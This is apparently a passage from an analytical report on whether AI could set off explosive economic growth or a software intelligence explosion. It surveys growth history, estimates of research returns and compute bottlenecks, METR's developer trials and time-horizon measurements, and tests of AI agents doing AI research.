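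World population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s. By then, Kremer's second assumption, that more output leads to more people, no longer held. Technology had begun to improve faster than population could respond, so incomes rose, and richer families eventually chose to have fewer children. Demographers call the fall in death rates, and the later fall in birth rates, the demographic transition. It ended the feedback loop in which a larger population produced more ideas and those ideas supported further population growth.

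This explanation accounts for both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, observes that labour, capital and technology could all grow in response to higher output for most of the past 10,000 years, but that labour has not done so since the demographic transition. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* likewise argues that models in which ideas get harder to find can explain both why growth has not risen since 1880 and why it would rise if higher output produced more people.

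As Erdil and Besiroglu argue, AI workers could restore the loop because a company can spend its revenue on more of them. The number it can add each year depends mainly on how fast it can get chips and electricity.

The loop can make growth accelerate even if β is 3.1. Suppose AI and robots do all the work, the economy reinvests a fixed share of its output, and land and other inputs that cannot grow account for 10 per cent of production. A 10 per cent improvement in technology can then eventually support about 2.6 times as many workers and machines, because each addition to output pays for more of both. Growth accelerates because this increase more than offsets ideas becoming about 34 per cent harder to find. If the fixed inputs account for a third of production, which Kremer considers a generous estimate for land in poor farming societies, the number of workers and machines grows by 33 per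 cent, which is slightly too little for growth to accelerate.

This argument holds only if AI can do nearly all work, including physical work. If people remain essential, labour still cannot grow with output. The argument also depends on investors continuing to buy more AI as they get richer. Parents once had more children as their incomes rose, but later stopped doing so. Owners of AI could likewise spend their income on other things, or governments could limit the building of data centres and power stations. The history of population is also little help in judging a software intelligence explosion, in which the number of chips stays fixed.

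### A century and a half near 2 per cent

US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, a rate that multiplies income almost 20 times over 150 years. Electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived during this period, and none of them permanently changed the growth rate. Jones and Tonetti attribute much of the growth since 1950 to automation, but automation did not make growth accelerate either.

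The simplest prediction from this record is that AI, like earlier technologies, will help keep growth near 2 per cent. This prediction deserves some weight, because people living through earlier inventions also had good reasons to think them exceptional. But Bloom and colleagues estimate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. It has done so by sending more people to university and moving a larger share of workers into research, and neither trend can continue forever. Without AI, growth might well fall below 2 per cent.

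The record of steady growth is compatible with either of two outcomes. AI could merely replace the growth in human researchers that is running out, or it could add researchers much faster than universities ever did and raise the growth rate. The outcome depends on how fast research effort grows, and the past 150 years contain no case of it growing tenfold in a few years.

### Electric motors

The economic historian Paul David studied the adoption of electric power in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in US factories. Their share took about two more decades to pass half. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, some 40 years after Edison's station opened.

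Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept everything else, including the long overhead shafts and leather belts that carried power to each machine. Machines still had to stand near the shafts, usually in buildings of several storeys, and a fault in the shafts could stop the whole factory. The large gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Owners could then put up lighter single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

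Few owners would demolish a working factory to do this, so electrification was delayed until old buildings wore out or demand justified new ones. Annual productivity growth in manufacturing was about 5 percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and David found that the spread of electric motors statistically accounted for about half of the increase.

If AI follows this pattern, firms will at first use it for single tasks within their old routines and gain little. Larger gains will come when they reorganise around it, perhaps decades later. This pattern seems a good guide for hospitals, schools and government offices. It is a poorer guide where a firm can change its routines by changing its software, or where an AI system can take over an entire job with little more reorganisation than a new employee would need. Unlike the electric motor, AI could also help to plan the new routines.

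The comparison with electric motors applies least to AI research, where a laboratory can use better software almost immediately. Electric motors also did little to speed up the invention of better electric motors. Their slow spread is therefore a reason to expect economic growth to lag behind AI progress, but it is hardly evidence that AI progress itself will be slow.

### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". US output per hour grew by about 2.8 per cent a year between 1947 and 1973. From 1973 to 1995 it grew by only about 1.5 per cent a year, although Moore's Law implies that the number of transistors on a chip rose about 2,000-fold in that time. Economists call this the productivity paradox.

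David proposed that computers were repeating the history of electric motors, and for a while he seemed to be right. Output per hour grew by nearly 3 per cent a year between 1995 and 2004, but growth then fell back to about its earlier rate. Bloom and colleagues cite Robert Gordon's view that the revival was temporary.

The paradox has other possible explanations. Computers were a small part of all business equipment in the 1980s, so even rapid improvement in them could add little overall. Official statistics also tend to miss gains in quality and convenience, particularly in services. And computers did only some of the tasks in most jobs, leaving the rest to people. This last explanation fits the whole record best, because the small share of computers should have mattered less as they spread, and mismeasurement alone would not make growth rise in 1995 and fall again in 2004.

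Computers are the best precedent for enormous technical progress with a modest economic effect. If AI follows the same pattern, its abilities could improve a thousandfold while growth stays within a percentage point or two of its old rate. Computers become a less useful guide as AI takes over the tasks they left to people. A system that does nearly all of those tasks has no close precedent, so economists cannot estimate its effect on growth from the record of computers.

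### Which pattern to look for

Steady or fast AI progress would not by itself distinguish these histories, because companies are also hiring more researchers and buying more chips. Moore's Law looked just as impressive for 40 years while depending on ever more research. Better evidence for an explosion would be progress that keeps speeding up while human staff and computing power grow no faster than before. If AI does many times more research each year and the rate of progress hardly changes, then AI research resembles chip design after software took over the layouts, and some other input is limiting progress.

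A few years without a productivity boom in the wider economy would be weak evidence against an explosion, since electric motors took about 40 years to produce a boom and computers took more than 20. A boom would not be strong evidence for an explosion either, because the surges of the 1920s and of 1995 to 2004 each lasted about a decade and did not permanently raise growth. Kremer's pattern, in which growth keeps rising as the number of workers does, would be much stronger evidence. It should appear in an economy where output pays for more AI workers and those workers raise output, and it should continue well after firms have finished reorganising.

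## Statistical estimates from the record of AI research

Several groups have estimated r for AI software much as Bloom and colleagues did for chips. They divide the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles in a year by the number of times research effort doubles.

In Tadepalli's central estimates, staff at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, or 1.24 doublings, and algorithms have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, or 1.33 doublings. Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives an r of 1.07, so progress in the basic model would accelerate, though only just. If efficiency had grown 2.2-fold a year instead, r would be 0.92 and progress would slow down. The data are nowhere near good enough to tell these two cases apart.

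### Chess and other software

Estimating r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort assumes that both have grown steadily for a long time. If a laboratory keeps the same staff for a year and still improves its software, effort has not grown, so the calculation gives an infinite r, even if each idea was harder to find than the last.

Erdil and colleagues found a large error of this kind in the record of Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Between 2013 and 2024 the program's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year, while the number of tests its developers completed each day grew by 23 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. They then fitted the whole equation to 255 measurements of the program's strength, allowing for sudden jumps like the one in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network. This gave a λ of 0.39,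 a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83, with a range of about 0.53 to 1.12. Progress would therefore accelerate according to the cruder estimate, but would probably slow down according to the better one.

Chess has the most detailed data of any software field, but the estimate measures research effort in tests rather than people, so it is better evidence about the value of extra experiments than of extra researchers. Developers may also have run more tests when the program seemed promising, which could bias r in either direction. The tests do seem to matter, since a link this strong would arise by chance only about four times in a thousand. When Erdil and colleagues ran the same check on the US economy, they could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity, which weakens the case for an r of about 0.3 there.

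For most other fields, researchers have only an average rate of progress over several years. Erdil and colleagues combine that average with a count of people who published on the subject and with loose starting assumptions, which alone would allow any r from 0.03 to 37. Tadepalli lists several later estimates, including two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill and one by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, all from 2025.

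| Field and source | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming, Erdil and colleagues | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision, Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, Erdil and colleagues | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
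| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Logic solvers, Erdil and colleagues | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

In Forethought's 2025 report on automated AI research, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put r for software between 1 and 4. Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill's range for language models is an exception.

The table contains less evidence than its length suggests, partly because three of the rows concern the same field. The high value for logic solvers, which find values that make a logical formula true, also depends on a doubling time of two years that Erdil and colleagues inferred rather than measured directly. They based it on Moore's Law and a statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

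λ and β are much less certain on their own than r is. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues' λ could be anything from 0.29 to 6.0, so the 17 months in Chan and colleagues' worked case is a very rough figure.

### Which kind of efficiency

Published rates of algorithmic progress vary even more than the estimates of r. The last column of this table divides each rate by the same growth in laboratory staff, 1.24 doublings a year.

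| What has become more efficient | Months per doubling | r |
|---|---|---|
| Training, at the recent pace, from software alone | 4.5 | 2.15 |
| Running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 7.1 | 1.36 |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 8.4 | 1.15 |
| Training a language model to GPT-2's level, 2019–2026 | 8.9 | 1.09 |
| Training image classifiers, 2012–2022 | 9 | 1.07 |
| Training, counting only gains that are the same at every scale, 2012–2023 | 96 | 0.10 |

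Chan and colleagues use the 4.5-month figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) gives almost the same rate, about sixfold a year. The GPT-2 row comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who report that the computing power needed to match that 2019 model's accuracy at predicting text fell 700-fold in seven years. Tadepalli collected the other four.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old models with and without particular innovations and found that most of the gains depended on scale, which is why the last row is so low. An innovation that saves a lot of computing power in a huge training run may save almost none in a small one. If the number of chips is fixed and training runs stop growing, a laboratory might not get many more gains of this kind.

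Several of the rates are measured from 2012, but the staff figures start in late 2022. If research effort grew more slowly in the earlier years, dividing those rates by its recent growth makes r too low.

Most of the rates also measure the cost of training a model, but the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on the cost of running one. Chan and colleagues think running costs may be falling even faster than training costs, but the evidence is thin. The table's 7.1-month figure comes from the prices of open models between April 2024 and November 2025, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The underlying annual gain could be anywhere from 1.5-fold to almost sevenfold.

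Unadjusted prices would be a poor substitute. The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, but part of that decline comes from cheaper chips and companies' pricing decisions. Developers also use extra computing power to train small models to imitate large ones. This makes the small models cheap to run, but a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have to divert that computing power from other work.

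### What counts as research effort

Laboratories use ideas from universities and from one another, so their own staff are only part of the research effort behind their progress. The number of research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector has grown by only about 23 per cent a year. With efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year, using that growth rate instead of the rate for laboratory staff would raise r from 1.07 to about 4.4. Neither count is clearly right, because many people in the wider sector do nothing to improve leading models, but laboratories plainly rely on the work of some of them.

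Counting computing power has the opposite effect. According to figures from Ho and Whitfill that Tadepalli cites, laboratories' spending on compute grew 3.7-fold a year and made up about two thirds of their research spending. Weighting the growth of compute by two thirds and the growth of staff by one third makes research effort grow about 3.2-fold a year, which lowers r from 1.07 to 0.80.

A software intelligence explosion would require a higher r still, because it adds researchers without adding chips. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is 1, r multiplied by the weight on labour has to exceed 1. With a weight of one third, r has to be above 3. Multiplying Ho and Whitfill's estimates by that weight lowers them from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. Only the top of the language-model range, where r is 3.21 before multiplication, still allows an explosion.

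This cut by a factor of three is the most important correction to the published estimates, but it assumes that the supply of experiments is fixed when the number of chips is fixed. If better algorithms also let a laboratory run every useful experiment on less computing power, then researchers and experiments both multiply as software improves, and the cut is not needed. The correction therefore depends heavily on whether the experiments that produce new ideas can continue to need little computing power.

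### Two opposite answers about compute

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily laboratories can replace computing power with researchers. They assembled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year and includes its wages, number of employees and computing power, along with the price of renting chips. If a company minimises its costs, they can estimate σ from how its mix of researchers and computing power responds to their relative price.

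They estimated σ at 2.58 when they counted all research compute as the input, which implies that researchers could easily replace compute. When they counted experiments close in size to the company's leading models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Allowing for errors in the data, the two ranges are roughly 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7, which do not overlap.

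A hypothetical laboratory shows how the same record can support both answers. Suppose that over several years computing power becomes ten times cheaper, wages stay the same, and the laboratory ends up with 400 times as much computing power per researcher. Compute per researcher has risen by far more than its price fell, so the estimate of σ is about 2.6. But suppose training the laboratory's leading models also takes 400 times as much computing power. Each researcher can then run the same number of leading-size experiments as before, but each one costs 40 times as much. The laboratory has not replaced experiments with researchers despite the rise in price, so the estimate of σ is zero.

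Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The version with all research compute uses better data. But adding the size of the company's training runs to the calculation completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

Much of the data is guesswork. The employee counts include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu estimated research compute from a single press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. As a result, the number of leading-size experiments that a company can run never changes in their data. In the second version, training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why that version fits 98 per cent of the variation and makes the close fit poor evidence for it.

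A σ of zero is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the record. If σ were zero and the number of leading-size experiments had stayed constant, hiring would have added nothing to research effort at these companies for a decade. Yet the efficiency of training language models more than doubled every year on average. A σ of zero could still be right if ideas did not get harder to find, or if most of the progress came from elsewhere. It seems more likely that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of large experiments.

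### Epoch AI and Davidson on the compute bottleneck

Before these estimates, Epoch AI argued for a bottleneck by analogy with other industries. Economists often find that inputs complement each other, and a study of US manufacturing estimated σ at 0.7 for labour and capital. According to Epoch AI, a value that low would stop a software explosion before efficiency improved tenfold.

The basic model gives a similar result. With equal weights and a σ of 0.7, unlimited AI researchers could raise research effort to at most about five times its original level. If β is 1, progress returns to its original pace once software is five times as efficient.

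Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that σ for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. He first objects to extrapolating from studies of manufacturing, which typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands or millions. Economists find higher values of σ over longer periods, perhaps because firms invent ways of working that suit whichever input has become plentiful. AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise a laboratory in this way within weeks.

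This is a good reason to distrust the estimate of 0.7, but it does not show that the true value is higher. The value of σ could also fall over a large enough range, once researchers had used up the easy ways to save compute.

Davidson also argues that the manufacturing figures imply an implausibly low speed limit. Those figures measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would become six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one. If that is right, a staff of excellent humans would exceed the limit that a σ of 0.7 sets for unlimited superintelligence. Davidson thinks unlimited AI researchers could speed up progress at least tenfold by stopping failed experiments early, designing better ones and optimising every layer of the software. However, eight people's guesses are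 weak evidence, and finding these savings would take time.

Davidson's most important argument is that laboratories need experiments rather than computing power itself, and better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Sceptics answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the leading models, which keep growing. Davidson points out that leading training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run far fewer experiments near that size than it could ten years ago. He argues that if these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

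That is reasonable evidence against a σ close to zero, but laboratories also hired many more researchers over the same decade, which may have hidden part of the slowdown. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, by Henry Josephson's team at the University of Chicago, provides evidence on the other side. It reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. If that holds generally, experiments that use little computing power will mostly find the less valuable ideas.

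It is possible to work out roughly how much the disagreement over σ matters. Suppose a laboratory gets unlimited AI researchers on the first day, nothing makes experiments cheaper, and software efficiency was previously doubling every 4.5 months. With λ and β both at 1 and equal weights on labour and compute, the first year looks like this:

| σ | Most that research effort can rise | Gain in software efficiency | Time that gain takes at the old pace |
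|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4.7 times | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 10 times | 1.3 years |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 60 times | 2.2 years |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 1,900 times | 4.1 years |

Even with a limit of 32 times, only about two years of progress would happen in one year, because ideas get harder to find as software improves. Davidson defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware, and puts the chance of one at 10 to 40 per cent. Under the assumptions in the table, a gain that large is possible only if σ is at least 0.94. It could happen at a lower σ if experiments needed less compute as algorithms improved, which is why that argument matters more than his others.

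### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli's model covers how AI replaces human researchers but leaves out experiments. In it, AI research consists of many tasks, and AI can improve in "capability", the share of tasks it can do at all, or in "efficiency", the amount of work each unit of computing power does on those tasks. Doing a task better also counts as a gain in efficiency.

Neither automating more tasks nor running AI on less compute can make up for a lack of the other. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips for AI to do the work of 1,000 more. If AI learns to do 99 per cent of tasks but needs as much compute for each task as before, the laboratory can never do more work than 2,000 people, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. If AI instead needs a millionth of the compute but can still do only half of the tasks, people have to do the rest,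 and with Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, research output stays below 5.9 times what the humans could produce alone.

Each of these limits has to rise fast enough to offset ideas getting harder to find. Tadepalli therefore calculates two versions of r. One is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The other is the same number for the limit set by the remaining human tasks. An explosion needs both to be above 1, and the lower one determines how strongly progress accelerates.

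The efficiency ratio is 1.07, the figure used at the start of this section's calculations. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the rate at which open models became cheaper to run, and a sixth each to the rates for language models, image classifiers and gains that are the same at every scale. The last rate is much lower than the others, so leaving it out and keeping the other weights in proportion would raise the ratio to 1.26.

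The capability ratio is harder to estimate, because nobody has a complete list of the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead:

1. Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs, so software alone would double it about every 285 days.
2. In METR's collection of tasks, each doubling of the time horizon covers about 60 per cent of the remaining hours of human work.
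3. Software alone would therefore shrink the share of research that only people can do by about 69 per cent a year.
4. With σ at 0.61, and research effort growing as fast as laboratory staff have, a fall of about 28 per cent a year would be enough. Comparing the two as continuous rates gives a ratio of 3.45.

The 60 per cent figure comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, none of which took people more than 18.5 hours on average. If Tadepalli had fitted the same curve to every task longer than an hour, each doubling would cover only about 30 per cent of the remaining work, and the ratio would fall to about 1.4, which is still above 1.

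A larger problem is the assumption that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no task longer than it. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring. Deciding which of two research directions is more promising may take an expert ten minutes, but it has no clear goal or automatic scoring. If a few short tasks like this resist automation, people could remain a bottleneck long after the time horizon has reached months. No one has directly estimated σ between AI and human researchers either, so Tadepalli uses the value of 0.61 from Epoch AI's GATE model.

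### What the simulations show

Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. In 95 per cent of draws, the efficiency ratio was between 0.45 and 2.52, and the capability ratio was between 0.60 and 8.22. The efficiency ratio was above 1 in 56 per cent of draws, the capability ratio in 85 per cent, and both in 49 per cent. Only capability was fast enough in 37 per cent, only efficiency in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent.

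Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent figure is not the probability of an explosion. The ranges span the published evidence, and nobody knows how likely each value is. Because the central estimates are so close to the threshold, almost any simulation with wide ranges would have produced a result near 50 per cent.

Efficiency was the lower ratio in 80 per cent of draws, and this result is more robust. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. Published data from a laboratory on how quickly its own models were becoming cheaper to run, at a fixed level of performance, would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than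 another estimate of time horizons.

The simulations leave out experiment compute. If σ between researchers and experiments is below 1, an explosion also needs the supply of useful experiments to grow quickly enough, so fewer than 49 per cent of the draws would meet the conditions for one. Other omissions lower the estimate. The model cannot represent full automation because people always keep some research tasks. It also treats AI with far better judgement than any human researcher as only more efficient, although such AI might find ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would.

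### How strong the feedback is now

An r above 1 would have its full effect only once AI did most of the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself today, while people still do much of the work. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index and calculate that progress would keep accelerating without extra staff or chips if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

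Cunningham and colleagues put the actual effect at about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. The figure is rough because it relies on reports of how much faster AI makes engineers, and faster coding does not necessarily speed up discoveries by the same amount. They also find that the effect has been growing, but it would have to become about two thirds larger to reach their threshold.

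## Controlled tests and experiments

Engineers' reports of how much faster AI makes them can be badly wrong, as METR found in a randomised trial from February to June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. METR paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to do 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. A typical task took two hours.

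The developers listed their tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. Earlier studies had often counted lines of code or completed changes, which AI can increase even if no more work gets done. Defining each task before the coin flip avoided this problem.

A task that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it. The developers had expected 76 minutes, and after the trial they still believed AI had cut the time to about 80 minutes. Economists had predicted 61 minutes and machine-learning experts 62.

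The measured slowdown is now out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old, and fewer than half of them had used the trial's main code editor before. They also knew their projects very well, and the projects had strict standards and averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is more worrying, because newer models do not obviously make people better at judging how long a task would have taken without help.

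### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
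| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, so some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

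Suppose AI halves the time needed for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the tasks are equally long, AI saves a quarter of the total time. But if the developer submits only tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no saving. Time is also harder to measure when agents work unsupervised, because a developer can do something else while waiting and may not know how many minutes to record for each task.

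*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI sped up work by 6 per cent across all tasks and by 12 per cent on those where developers had predicted a substantial gain. Developers could therefore tell to some extent where AI would help, so leaving such tasks out of the experiment would lower the estimate. But nobody can work out from the submitted tasks how much AI would have sped up the missing ones.

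In METR's newest design, participants don't have to give up AI. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

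The pilot comes close to the direct test of marginal returns to intelligence that would settle part of the argument with Amodei, because the task and the human hours stayed fixed while the model improved. The gain is large for a change between two recent models, but it comes from a single task with an obvious measure of success. The pilot also counted only active human time, not time spent waiting for computers, so it cannot show how much slow experiments would hold a laboratory back.

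### More code, but not as much more software

Faster programmers do not always produce proportionally more software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 firms. The firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at recent adopters with changes at firms that had not yet adopted the tools. This method is weaker than random assignment because firms chose when to adopt, but it measures the output of whole firms.

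Both coding assistants and more independent agents raised coding productivity, but output rose less. With agents, code review caused the delay. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

This is the kind of weak link that Jones and Tonetti describe. If writing code takes 60 per cent of the time needed for a change and review takes 40 per cent, an agent that writes code instantly makes the whole process at most 2.5 times as fast. If review then takes twice as long, the maximum speedup falls to 1.25 times. AI might also take over review, but someone would then have to trust it to find another AI's mistakes.

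### How METR measures time horizons

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so most evidence about AI's abilities comes from giving AI systems tasks to do alone. METR's time horizon, which Tadepalli used to estimate how quickly AI takes over research tasks, is the best-known summary. METR researchers introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They measure it as follows:

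1. People with relevant expertise do a large set of software and research tasks, and METR records how long each takes them.
2. An AI system attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50 per cent.

If a system succeeds on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks, its time horizon is four hours. The system may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes, because the horizon measures the task's difficulty, not the AI's speed. A firm that needs reliable work would care more about its results on one-hour tasks.

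In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which used a larger set of tasks. On these tasks, the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023. The older tasks had given a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, so changing the tasks alone made recent progress look about a quarter faster. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update put the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, or 110 days, and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

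These figures suggest that progress on such tasks has sped up, but not that AI caused it, since laboratories were also adding chips and staff.

### How reliable the trend is

The growth rate of AI time horizons is easier to measure than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but it would leave the doubling time unchanged because it multiplies every horizon by the same factor.

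An error that grew with task length would be more serious. If METR happened to give its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, their times would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data.

Long tasks are also scarce. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the 12-hour horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved nearly every task in the collection, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. METR (2026) found that correcting one mistake in its statistical model lowered recent horizon estimates by up to 20 per cent but affected earlier ones less. METR has since added much longer tasks, though it had to estimate how long people would take to complete them.

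Equal multiples of the time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2- to 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. A system that could do three-minute tasks therefore needed only a small improvement to do 30-minute ones, but a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the fast growth in earlier horizons may reflect this easy stretch. But if the horizon keeps doubling at the same pace beyond 30 minutes, the underlying ability must be improving faster than before.

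### Why passing a test can overstate useful work

Much real work lacks the clear goals and automatic scores of METR's original tasks. In March 2026, Whitfill and colleagues at METR reported that project maintainers would not merge many AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark. Tests check whether a program behaves correctly in the cases their author thought of, but maintainers also have to decide whether other people will be able to understand and extend the code.

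METR has begun to measure such judgement. Its November update, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included open-ended tasks alongside the longer ones. In one open-ended task, AI systems designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score. METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

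AI models are also getting better at designing tests. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But METR expects that trends will remain difficult to establish on tasks whose results are hard to check.

Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores of any models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at 80 per cent success, the time horizons implied by scores on that index are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measures on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

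If the gap between tests and real work were constant, with useful horizons always a thirtieth of measured ones, useful horizons would double just as often. They would reach any given length about five doublings later, which is a year and a half at the current rate. But Naam reports that the gap is growing. If so, useful horizons are doubling more slowly than the ones METR measures, and forecasts that extrapolate METR's trend will give too early a date for automated research.

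### AI systems doing AI research

Several tests have AI agents improve AI directly. The simplest is a loop Andrej Karpathy published in 2026, in which an agent edits a training program, runs it, and keeps the change if the result is better. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes several tests that extend this approach. PostTrainBench, by Rank and colleagues (2026), applies it to post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into a useful assistant. InferenceBench applies it to the systems that run finished models.

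Progress on this kind of work would directly help AI research, but each test mostly measures progress on a single problem that the agent did not choose. Human researchers also apply lessons from one project to the next, and few of these tests measure whether agents do.

Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have in some cases autonomously found better solutions than human experts. They include work of this kind by an automated researcher, described by Wen and colleagues in April 2026, that worked on a problem in AI safety. Chan and colleagues also report that AI sometimes predicts more accurately than experts which research ideas will succeed. In an early demonstration, an automated system proposed ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference.

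Predicting which ideas will work is a form of judgement, so the boundary between what AI can and cannot do is less clear than METR's open-ended tasks might suggest. What AI can do may depend on whether it has many past examples to learn from. A laboratory has records of thousands of experiments and their results, but far fewer examples of people choosing fruitful new directions.

The evidence on whole projects is less favourable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) presents two case studies from July and concludes that agents could not yet do open-ended research on their own. It also concedes that AI might greatly speed up AI research without this ability. If a few hundred people chose the directions and millions of agents did the rest, progress could be much faster than today until those people became the bottleneck.

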